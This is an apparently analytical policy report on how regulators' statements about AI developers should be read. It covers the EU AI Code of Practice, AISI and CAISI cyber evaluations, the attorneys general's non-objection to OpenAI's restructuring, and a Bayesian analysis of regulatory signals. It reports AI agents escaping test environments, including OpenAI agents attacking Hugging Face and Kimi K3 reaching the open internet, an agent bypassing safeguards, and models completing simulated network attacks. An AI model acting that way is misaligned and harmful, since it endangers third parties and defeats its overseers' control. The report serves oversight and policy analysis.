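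A company could also rewrite its framework twice while the opinion and the signatory list stayed the same. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission may reassess the Code's adequacy. Signatories must reassess their frameworks every year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that their risks are no longer acceptable. They must give each update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

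Article 56(6) allows the Commission to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" by an implementing act, a binding measure which it adopts through a formal procedure involving the member states. The August 2025 opinion is a different and weaker instrument, but commentators soon confused the two. Partnership on AI wrote in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the Board and the Commission had "approved" the Code. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *EU AI Act* that the two bodies' endorsement gave the Code "general validity", the Act's phrase for the effect of an implementing act.

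Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, concluded in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", whereas the Commission tells companies that signing will give them "more legal certainty". Both can be right, since a signatory may have a clearer idea of what officials will ask for and still not know whether its response will satisfy them.

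### Do the adequacy opinion, the disclaimer and "increased trust" fit together?

The Code's opening objectives include a disclaimer that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. But the Commission writes in its FAQ that providers who adhere "benefit from increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders".

The disclaimer is consistent with the opinion that the Code is adequate, because a company can follow an adequate code and still fail to comply with the law. The word "conclusive" also leaves room for adherence to count as some evidence of compliance, and CADE notes that it may do so when officials supervise a company. An official who sees that a company has carried out the Code's steps has reason to expect compliance but can still find a breach.

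The Commission promises these providers increased trust on the grounds that they are "transparent about the measures they implement". But they are transparent mainly towards the Commission, since the public is entitled at most to summaries. A hospital choosing an AI system cannot see most of the documents that are supposed to justify its increased trust. Their transparency is therefore a much better reason for the Commission to trust these providers than for anyone else to.

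The hospital could instead rely on the Commission's judgement, as a bank relies on an auditor's. But it would need a judgement about the particular company, which the signatory list doesn't contain.

The Commission's sentence is also about providers that adhere to the Code, but a company only has to sign the Code to be listed. According to the Commission, the signatures let the AI Office know who "intends to adhere". The Commission also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during the first year. So a company could have been on the list in August 2025 with important parts of its security programme unfinished.

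In practice, the Commission's increased trust seems to mean mostly simpler supervision. For companies that adhere to the Code, officials will focus on whether they follow it, while other companies may face more questions. This is a sensible use of a small staff, because checking 20 companies against one document is easier than checking them against 20 different ones. But customers can infer little about a product's risks from how easy its maker is to supervise.

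The opinion, the disclaimer and the promise are therefore consistent if "trust" describes how the Commission expects to deal with signatories. A company that quotes the promise to customers as a reason to think its models are safe gives it a meaning that conflicts with the other two statements. Adherence does not establish whether the company has complied with the Act, and a company could comply and still release a model that caused harm.

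The European Commission could have prevented much of this confusion by writing that signatories are easier to supervise, but some of its wording encourages the stronger reading. In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, it describes the Code as a tool to help industry comply, "ensuring" that models on the European market are "safe and transparent", but a voluntary code cannot ensure this. On the same page, the Commission still writes that officials "will assess the adequacy of the Code", although they had done so almost a year earlier, so even a recently updated official page may be partly out of date.

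### xAI's partial signature

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Beneath its list of full signatories, the Commission notes that xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in demonstrating compliance on that subject.

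xAI has made the same commitments on safety frameworks as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not signed the European code's copyright commitments. A headline saying that xAI had rejected the code would therefore mislead a reader concerned about catastrophic risk, while one saying that it had signed would mislead a novelist who wants to know what the company will do about her copyright.

It is less clear how much of the "increased trust" xAI should receive. The Commission bases this trust on transparency, and xAI declined to sign the Transparency chapter. But that chapter mainly concerns technical documentation, and xAI must still give officials the documents that matter most for severe risks. The Commission says the compliance benefit depends on which chapters a company has signed, but does not explain whether the trust does too.

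### What AISI and CAISI say about the limits of their tests

AISI and CAISI publish findings about models, not judgments of their developers' policies. In the 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the testers did not assess whether any developer had a good framework or had followed it. They are careful about what the scores establish, but their caveats are scattered through the reports and easy to leave out of a summary.

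AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was told to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network. Because the simulation had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

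AISI was equally careful about Mythos Preview's failure to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the part of the simulation that involved ordinary IT. AISI also expected scores to rise if it allowed more than 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A security manager can learn some of what the model can do from the report, but should not treat the model's failures as the limit of its abilities.

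Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April was out of date about a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Both versions had the same public name. A supplier who quoted the April failure in June to reassure a factory owner would have misled him, even if the quotation was accurate.

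*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main caveat is that the results are preliminary. AISI and CAISI based them on "a small set of public and private benchmarks" and could run only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single 41-task benchmark, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

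Readers could draw opposite conclusions from the findings on Kimi K3. It performed "significantly below" the leading models, completing an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with their 28.5. In the 41-task benchmark, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did in 20 tasks on average. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it too could attack small, weakly defended systems. For a small firm with poor security, that conclusion matters much more than the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models.

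The comparison also needs care because the testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, while the public versions keep them on. And the assessment did not cover everything dangerous that Kimi K3 might do. According to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported in August that the model had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet.

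CAISI qualifies most of the overall judgements in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released. It also found that the model "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to hijack it or defeat its safeguards.

The test set-up matters more to customers than these hedges. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test the service that Z.ai sells. It warns that results for that service might differ, especially on security and safeguards. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove its refusals, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" that covers only misuse through prompts. Its biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether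 the answers were correct.

The wording of a request also made a large difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software without stating such a purpose. A company could truthfully advertise that GLM-5.2 "refused most malicious requests in US government tests" and still mislead buyers about its safeguards. The report includes many caveats about method but does not warn readers against treating it as a certificate or an endorsement.

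Published tests are most valuable when they contradict a developer. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Critics can examine these steps, unlike a general expression of official confidence or concern.

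Politicians may claim much more than the testers found. When CAISI released its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had compared particular models on performance, cost, security and adoption, and could not have established from this that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

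The American centre also has a stated national interest in such comparisons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Readers therefore have good reason to check its comparisons between American and Chinese models against somebody else's tests. This interest doesn't make its scores wrong, and the centre publishes enough of its methods for others to look for bias.

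### Limited assurance, non-objection and approval

Outsiders would learn more from limited assurance on a framework than they have from any public body so far, because it would cover the company's conduct and describe the checks behind the conclusion. The nearest equivalent in American state law will come from the private auditors in Illinois. An auditor could find that a developer has "substantially complied" after three months of testing or after a week of interviews, so readers will need to look at the description of the work, even though such a positive conclusion resembles reasonable assurance.

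When an authority issues a non-objection, it says that it does not intend to oppose a step. It may still have found many problems and lacked the power or the evidence to act. A non-objection can sound like limited assurance because both are worded negatively, but in limited assurance an auditor reports that she looked for problems and found none.

The US Food and Drug Administration makes this distinction in its letters about food ingredients. A company may notify the agency that it considers an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" for a particular use. If the agency sees no reason to challenge that conclusion, it replies that it has "no questions at this time" and adds that the letter does not affirm the ingredient's status. The company remains responsible for its conclusion, and the words "at this time" leave the agency free to ask questions later. In AI, the best-known non-objection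 is the one two attorneys general gave OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

The clearest examples of approval still come from other industries. When an aviation authority issues a type certificate, it has found that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. The manufacturer needs further approval for a major change to the design, and the authority can suspend the certificate if a serious fault emerges. China's registration of public chatbots, which is separate from algorithm filing, is closer to this kind of approval than anything in Europe or America, because officials test a service's answers before it opens to the public. But they look largely for forbidden content, so a chatbot could pass even if its developer had no plan for catastrophic risks.

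The European Commission has not used its power to approve the Code by giving it general validity. Even if it did, that approval would not extend to OpenAI's framework.

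## What did two attorneys general say about OpenAI's safety oversight, and how was it read?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California said they would not object to OpenAI's plan to reorganise. They obtained written commitments about who makes safety decisions at OpenAI but did not judge its safety framework or its models. Some readers still took the outcome as official approval. Just over a year later, both offices were investigating the company and California had sued it.

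### How the plan changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

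Under the version of the restructuring plan that OpenAI published that December, the new company would have run the whole business, while a separate nonprofit would have done charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by four campaigners including a former OpenAI employee.

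On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company.

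Jennings' office attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described a "constructive dialogue" with the two offices and told Fortune the company had made several changes as a result. Both sides agree that the officials influenced the plan, although neither official had formally rejected anything. Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring immediately.

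### Why attorneys general have a say

A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors if they give away its property, and its beneficiaries are often too scattered to act. American states therefore let the attorney general act for them. In Delaware, Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office described in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta relied on a state statute that makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

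Jennings and Bonta approached OpenAI much as an attorney general would approach a charity that wanted to sell its hospital to a company. The attorney general would ask whether the price was fair and whether the money would still help the sick, but would not normally test the surgeons' skill. Jennings' office lists three aims: the safety mission should come before the new company's financial interests, the nonprofit should keep control, and the nonprofit should be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

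The closest California's memorandum comes to a legal test is its requirement that the restructuring be "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Even this may not be a finding by Bonta, because the sentence lists fairness among the points he relied on in deciding not to object. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant (a right to more shares later). An investment bank can help judge whether that exchange is fair, but its valuation would not show whether OpenAI's models are dangerous.

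### The eight commitments

Jennings made her statement conditional on eight commitments, which her office published:

1. The nonprofit keeps control of the new company, with the sole power to appoint its directors and the power to remove them.
2. The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and follows the principles of the OpenAI Charter, an earlier public statement of how OpenAI means to pursue that mission.
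3. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
4. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, and can require safeguards or halt a release.
5. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may observe all the company's board and committee meetings and receives all the information that its directors regularly receive.
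6. The nonprofit has access to the company's research, models, other technology and staff.
7. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, will not sit on the company's board.
8. OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance.

The committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. For example, if OpenAI's testers rated a new model just below the High threshold for biology, but the committee doubted that the tests had revealed everything the model can do, the committee could hold the model back or demand further safeguards. The commitment allows the committee to be stricter than the framework but does not oblige it to be. It is also no evidence for the thresholds themselves, since the committee would hardly need a power to override them if they were certain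 to be right.

The committee already had this power, which the Californian memorandum says it "has and will continue to have". The memorandum adds some protection. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security, and promptly send the contract to Bonta's office. The nonprofit must also notify his office before any material change to the committee's authority. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how far that authority extends, because the memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that Not For Private Gain describes as non-public.

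The nonprofit has less control than the first commitment suggests. Under the memorandum, its control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months.

### What the officials did not review

Delaware's announcement and California's memorandum both concern the company's governance. Neither mentions the Preparedness Framework by name or reports a test of any model. Both mention the "applicable risk thresholds," but only to establish that the committee can override them. Jennings' office named an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and said it had hired outside lawyers, but it named no technical evaluator.

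Her officials may well have asked about the framework in private. But the announcement gives no reason to think they examined whether OpenAI had set the High threshold in the right place or whether its safeguards worked.

The notice duties have the same focus. California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. OpenAI could rewrite its capability thresholds without giving notice, as long as the rewrite didn't change the committee's authority. Bonta's office may therefore have had no right to advance warning when OpenAI began revising its framework in August 2026, though it could have asked about the revision at its regular meetings with the company.

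Some of California's concerns had little to do with safety. The first numbered promise in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in the state, and the opening recitals mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. Bonta also listed staying in California among OpenAI's concessions when he spoke to Fortune. An elected state official may reasonably care about the state's economy, but that is another reason not to treat his decision as a verdict on safety.

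### Conditions and reserved powers in the memorandum

The California Attorney General's promise not to object had three conditions: OpenAI's business must not change so much that the information it had supplied would need updating, OpenAI must not have left out any fact material to the review, and the nonprofit's board must approve the restructuring.

According to a later clause, Bonta was "expressly and solely relying upon" information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were true, and was "unaware of any facts" to the contrary. This looks rather like the negative wording of limited assurance, but the memorandum doesn't describe what his staff checked or how. Bonta told Fortune that his office had conducted a "robust investigation" over a year and a half, so his staff may have checked a good deal. An insurer relying on the memorandum's description of the committee should still treat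 it as OpenAI's description, which the attorney general accepted.

The memorandum does not determine Bonta's or OpenAI's rights in any other transaction or litigation "concerning any subject", and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, and both sides must consent in writing to end it.

The memorandum also gives the state continuing sources of information about OpenAI, which a one-off decision not to sue would not have done. Members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every three months, or more often as needed. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. If it gives notice of one of the major changes listed above, the office may hire experts to review the change and charge the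 nonprofit for reasonable costs. The company must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year.

### From "no objection" to "endorsed"

Bonta described his decision modestly, telling Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* kept close to this, and its full headline adds that the two officials "Will Not Oppose" the restructuring. MLex's headline, *Delaware AG reaches deal with OpenAI on recapitalization* (2025), is also fair, since Jennings had obtained commitments in return. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had "cleared a critical regulatory hurdle", which was true of the transaction, but a hurried reader might think that OpenAI's technology had passed a test.

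Other reports made the decision sound more positive. In an early story, which Macau Daily Times published as *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the Associated Press reported that Jennings said "she approved the plan", but two paragraphs later that she "did not object". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a fuller version under the same headline. In its opening sentence, both attorneys general said they "would not oppose the plan". The agency had evidently found better wording, but the Macau paper had already printed the first version.

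The legal press was not always more precise. The headline of Montgomery (2025), *Del. Gives Nod To OpenAI Public Benefit Corp. Restructuring*, could mean either permission or praise. The largest overstatement came from AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications. Its article *Delaware approval reshapes AI regulatory compliance landscape* says Delaware "officially endorsed" the plan and calls the two states' decisions "dual approvals" and "twin endorsements". The same article correctly names the Statement of No Objection and reports that both offices would not oppose the plan in court, so the overstatement apparently comes from treating a decision not to sue as a recommendation.

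Chris Coons, a senator from Delaware, said he was "thrilled" by an agreement that would let OpenAI continue its work while "better protecting Americans" from the technology's risks (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). He also praised its effect on his state's reputation for corporate governance. The restructuring had only just taken place, however, and whether the agreement would protect anyone depended on how the committee used its powers.

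Jennings' office is partly responsible for the generous readings. In its announcement, the office said Delaware had secured "action on safety", and Jennings called OpenAI the "world leader" in its industry and spoke of "reinforcing guardrails". An official who has negotiated for a year naturally wants credit for the result. But the office did not mention that she had not assessed OpenAI's technical safeguards, and one sentence saying so would have helped.

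The stronger reading was also still in use in November 2026, when the summary of a Delaware news report described the state as having approved the restructuring a year earlier.

### What the critics made of it

Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring, but its assessment in November 2025 was fairly favourable. The four campaigners called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. They thought the committee's approval rights over safety decisions were the most important change.

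The campaigners worried most about the people who would use those rights. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the same person might have to block a profitable model to protect the mission while also answering to shareholders. The campaigners doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart. The memorandum requires the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to provide annual training on this conflict.

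The nonprofit's warrant makes the conflict worse, because it brings extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners feared this would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed and bias the committee's decisions about releases. The committee is legally required to consider only the mission, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The campaigners asked the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasoning in writing when it makes each important decision. They also wanted it to have full-time staff and its own experts, because part-time directors could hardly oversee a company with thousands of employees.

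The text has other limits. The rule that the mission comes first applies to safety and security but not explicitly to matters such as lobbying, and the company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lawyer in Jennings' office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but the campaigners argue that this promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

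Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. After the decision, the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Taylor answered that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now had a direct route to major resources. Both could be right, because Taylor was describing the nonprofit's legal powers and Weissman was asking whether it had used them.

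Bonta said he would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if it needed to.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, which Sài Gòn Giải Phóng described, citing NBC, in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

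In August, fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing behind the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* does not name Bonta or Jennings among the signatories. Their later actions give little support to any suspicion that the two offices were going easy on a company they had bargained with.

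Bonta announced his own investigation and issued a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September. The subpoena extended the inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* pointed out that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation. Delaware had also served an investigative subpoena by 2 November, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

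California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". About a year earlier, he had told Fortune that the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". The statements are compatible, because he was describing promises then and is now alleging misconduct, which no court has yet established. But anyone who had treated his statement to Fortune as a report on OpenAI's conduct would have been badly misled.

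California wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure test environments, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the complaint also covers at least 80 other incidents. According to NBC, OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 cases but made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

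Press accounts of the suit mention nuisance and unfair competition, but not a breach of the 2025 memorandum. Bonta didn't need to rely on the memorandum to sue, since he had reserved his rights in other litigation. But he filed in the court it names for disputes, so a reader could easily think he was enforcing it. Neither office appears to have said publicly whether it used its rights to notice or raised the incidents at the regular meetings. Those meetings are private, so the lack of public comment is weak evidence either way.

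There seems to be no public account of the Safety and Security Committee using its power to halt a release. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent bypassed several safeguards, but the coverage does not attribute the pause to the committee. The published commitments do not require OpenAI to disclose the committee's decisions, so a release the committee blocked could look like an ordinary delay.

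Halting a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during testing and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. But the committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and could probably have demanded a more secure test environment. It is not publicly known whether it did.

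## What can an outsider validly infer from a regulator's statement?

California sued OpenAI about a year after the state's attorney general decided in 2025 not to oppose the company's restructuring. That decision is evidence of good safety practices only to the extent that he would have been less likely to make it about a company with poor ones. If he would have been just as likely to do so, an outsider can learn nothing about OpenAI's safety from the decision.

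A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, to calculate how much a regulator's statement should change her view. She starts with a prior, the probability she gave to the framework being adequate before the statement. She also needs to know how often a regulator makes that statement about adequate frameworks and how often it makes the same statement about inadequate ones. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the statement's strength as evidence. No regulator seems to have published such rates, so the percentages for AI frameworks below are invented to show how the method works.

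### How much a favourable statement adds

Suppose that 100 of 200 frameworks are adequate, meaning that each would keep severe risks acceptably low if its developer followed it. A reader who knows only this should give any one framework even odds of being adequate. A lenient regulator then issues a non-objection to 90 of the adequate frameworks and 60 of the inadequate ones. Since 90 of its 150 non-objections went to adequate frameworks, a non-objection should raise the reader's belief that a framework is adequate from 50% to 60%. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.5 to 1.

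A strict regulator searches the documents properly and can object. It also clears 90 of the adequate frameworks, but only 15 of the inadequate ones. Adequate frameworks then account for 90 of its 105 non-objections, so an outsider's belief that a cleared framework is adequate should rise to about 86%. The two regulators might publish exactly the same sentence. They clear adequate frameworks at the same rate, so the difference in what an outsider can infer comes entirely from how many inadequate ones they stop.

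A lenient regulator's refusals are more informative than its non-objections. In the example, the regulator refuses 10 adequate frameworks and 40 inadequate ones, so a refusal should lower an outsider's confidence that a framework is adequate from 50% to 20%, while a non-objection should raise it only to 60%.

If a public body lists every framework it receives, it lists all 100 adequate ones and all 100 inadequate ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an outsider's belief that a listed framework is adequate stays at 50%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it is equally probable whatever the quality of the thing being judged.

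A statement can also be neutral evidence because the authority was examining something else. The two attorneys general who dealt with OpenAI examined its governance and its treatment of the charity. If a badly placed biology threshold would not have changed their decision, the decision is neutral evidence about that threshold. It may be slightly favorable evidence about the framework as a whole, since a company whose safety committee has real powers is perhaps more likely to keep a good framework.

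The prior matters as much as the statement. A reader who already gave a framework 80% would reach 86% after the lenient regulator's non-objection. A reader who began at 50% would reach the same 86% after the strict regulator's. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 27% after the lenient review and 60% after the strict one. Two people can therefore read the same statement correctly and still disagree about the developer.

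### What if nobody knows how strict the review was?

An outsider usually can't tell how strict a regulator's review was, since authorities seldom describe their checks in detail. Suppose she thinks lenient and strict reviews are equally likely. An inadequate framework then has a 37.5% chance of getting through (the average of 60% for a lenient review and 15% for a strict one), and a non-objection should raise her confidence that the framework is adequate from 50% to about 71%. A published page on what the regulator's staff had read and tested could move her towards 60% if the review looked lenient, or 86% if it looked strict.

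The regulator's record is also evidence of how strict it is. If half of all frameworks are inadequate, a strict regulator would clear five in a row only about 4% of the time, while a lenient one would do so about 24% of the time. Five straight clearances should therefore multiply an outsider's odds that the regulator is lenient rather than strict by about six. The industry could be unusually good, or the regulator could have persuaded companies to fix their drafts in private. Without some such explanation, though, the next non-objection from a regulator that has never objected doesn't deserve much weight.

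A strict review can also weaken with time. If developers learn exactly which questions officials ask, they can write frameworks that answer those questions and neglect the rest. If the share of inadequate frameworks that get through rose from 15% to 45%, a non-objection would justify only 67% confidence that a framework is adequate. Leitner and Williams examine whether bank regulators should disclose the models behind their stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the test's quality.

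### Silence

Suppose that 100 frameworks are adequate and 100 are inadequate, and that a regulator publicly criticises ten of the inadequate ones and none of the adequate ones. Of the 190 frameworks that escape criticism, 100 are adequate. An outsider who sees no criticism of a framework should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is adequate from 50% to about 53%.

If the regulator instead criticised eight in ten inadequate frameworks, its silence would raise confidence in a framework's adequacy to 83%. Silence is good evidence only when the regulator would probably have spoken up about a problem. For that, it needs to have read the framework, had time to form a view, and been willing to publish it. The AI Office has little time before a launch and can raise its doubts in private, so its silence on launch day is almost no evidence either way. Silence a year later would be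 stronger evidence if the Office had by then made a habit of publishing criticism.

If a regulator publicly criticises only one inadequate framework in ten, its criticism is still powerful evidence. If it never criticised adequate frameworks, its criticism would prove a framework inadequate. Even if it wrongly criticised one adequate framework in 100, its criticism would lower an outsider's belief that a framework is adequate from 50% to about 9%. Criticism from a regulator that rarely comments in public can therefore be well worth attention, although its silence is very weak evidence.

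### From an adequate text to a safe model

An adequate framework protects people only if its developer follows it. If developers follow 80% of adequate frameworks, the probability that a framework is both adequate and followed is about 69% after the strict regulator's non-objection, compared with 86% for adequacy alone. After the lenient regulator's non-objection, the probability of both is 48%.

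The 80% could easily be too high or too low. A company that wrote its framework carefully may also be careful to follow it. But a demanding framework is harder to comply with than a vague one, especially when a rival is about to release a better model, so companies with adequate frameworks could adhere to them less than other companies adhere to theirs. Starting in 2028, the Illinois audits should provide the first regular evidence on this.

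A developer can faithfully follow a good framework and still produce an unsafe model. Suppose that when developers follow an adequate framework, nine in ten of their models are safe, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The probability that the text is adequate, the developer follows it and the model is safe is then about 62%.

The probability that the model is safe is higher than this, because a model with little ability may be harmless even under a poor framework. If half of the models without an adequate, followed framework are safe anyway, the probability of safety is about 77%. The remaining 23% is the probability that the risk is higher than it should be, not the probability of a catastrophe.

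Under the same assumptions, the model had a 66% chance of being safe before any official spoke. The strict review raised confidence in the framework by 36 percentage points but confidence in the model's safety by only 11. The lenient review raised confidence in the model's safety by about three points, to 69%. A hospital deciding whether a particular model is safe to use therefore learns little from even a good review of the developer's framework, and would probably learn more from a competent test of the model.

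### Selected quotations

In practice, a reader often sees only the regulators' comments that the developer chose to quote. Suppose four authorities comment separately on a framework, each as lenient as the regulator that clears 60% of inadequate frameworks, and the developer puts one favourable comment on its website. An adequate framework will almost always receive at least one favourable comment out of four, but so will about 97% of inadequate frameworks. If the reader knows only that the developer found a favourable comment to quote, her belief that the framework is adequate should rise from 50% to about 51%.

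She could raise her estimate to about 84% if she learned that all four comments were favourable, but should lower it to about 2% if the other three were unfavourable. The quotation is the same in either case and may be accurate, so she needs to know how many authorities commented and to see the comments the developer left out.

### Repeated statements

Another error is to count repeated reports of one statement as separate evidence. If five newspapers report the same lenient non-objection and a reader applies the likelihood ratio of 1.5 once for each article, she reaches 88%, slightly above the level that a strict review would justify. The correct figure is still 60%, because the regulator examined the framework only once.

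Repetition of a regulator's statement is harder to spot when the people relying on it appear to exercise their own judgement. A bank lends to a developer partly because of the statement, the loan reassures an insurer, and the insurance reassures a customer. The customer thinks three institutions have looked at the developer, although perhaps only one has. To find out, she would have to check what the staff of each institution examined.

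Separate decisions by two authorities provide more evidence than one decision only to the extent that the authorities' information and methods differ. Two fully independent lenient non-objections would raise belief from 50% to 69%. If both authorities relied on the same company documents, and those documents left out an awkward fact, the second decision would add very little. This is a reason to be cautious about counting the Delaware and California decisions on OpenAI as two separate pieces of evidence.

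### Should readers assume the worst about what a company leaves out?

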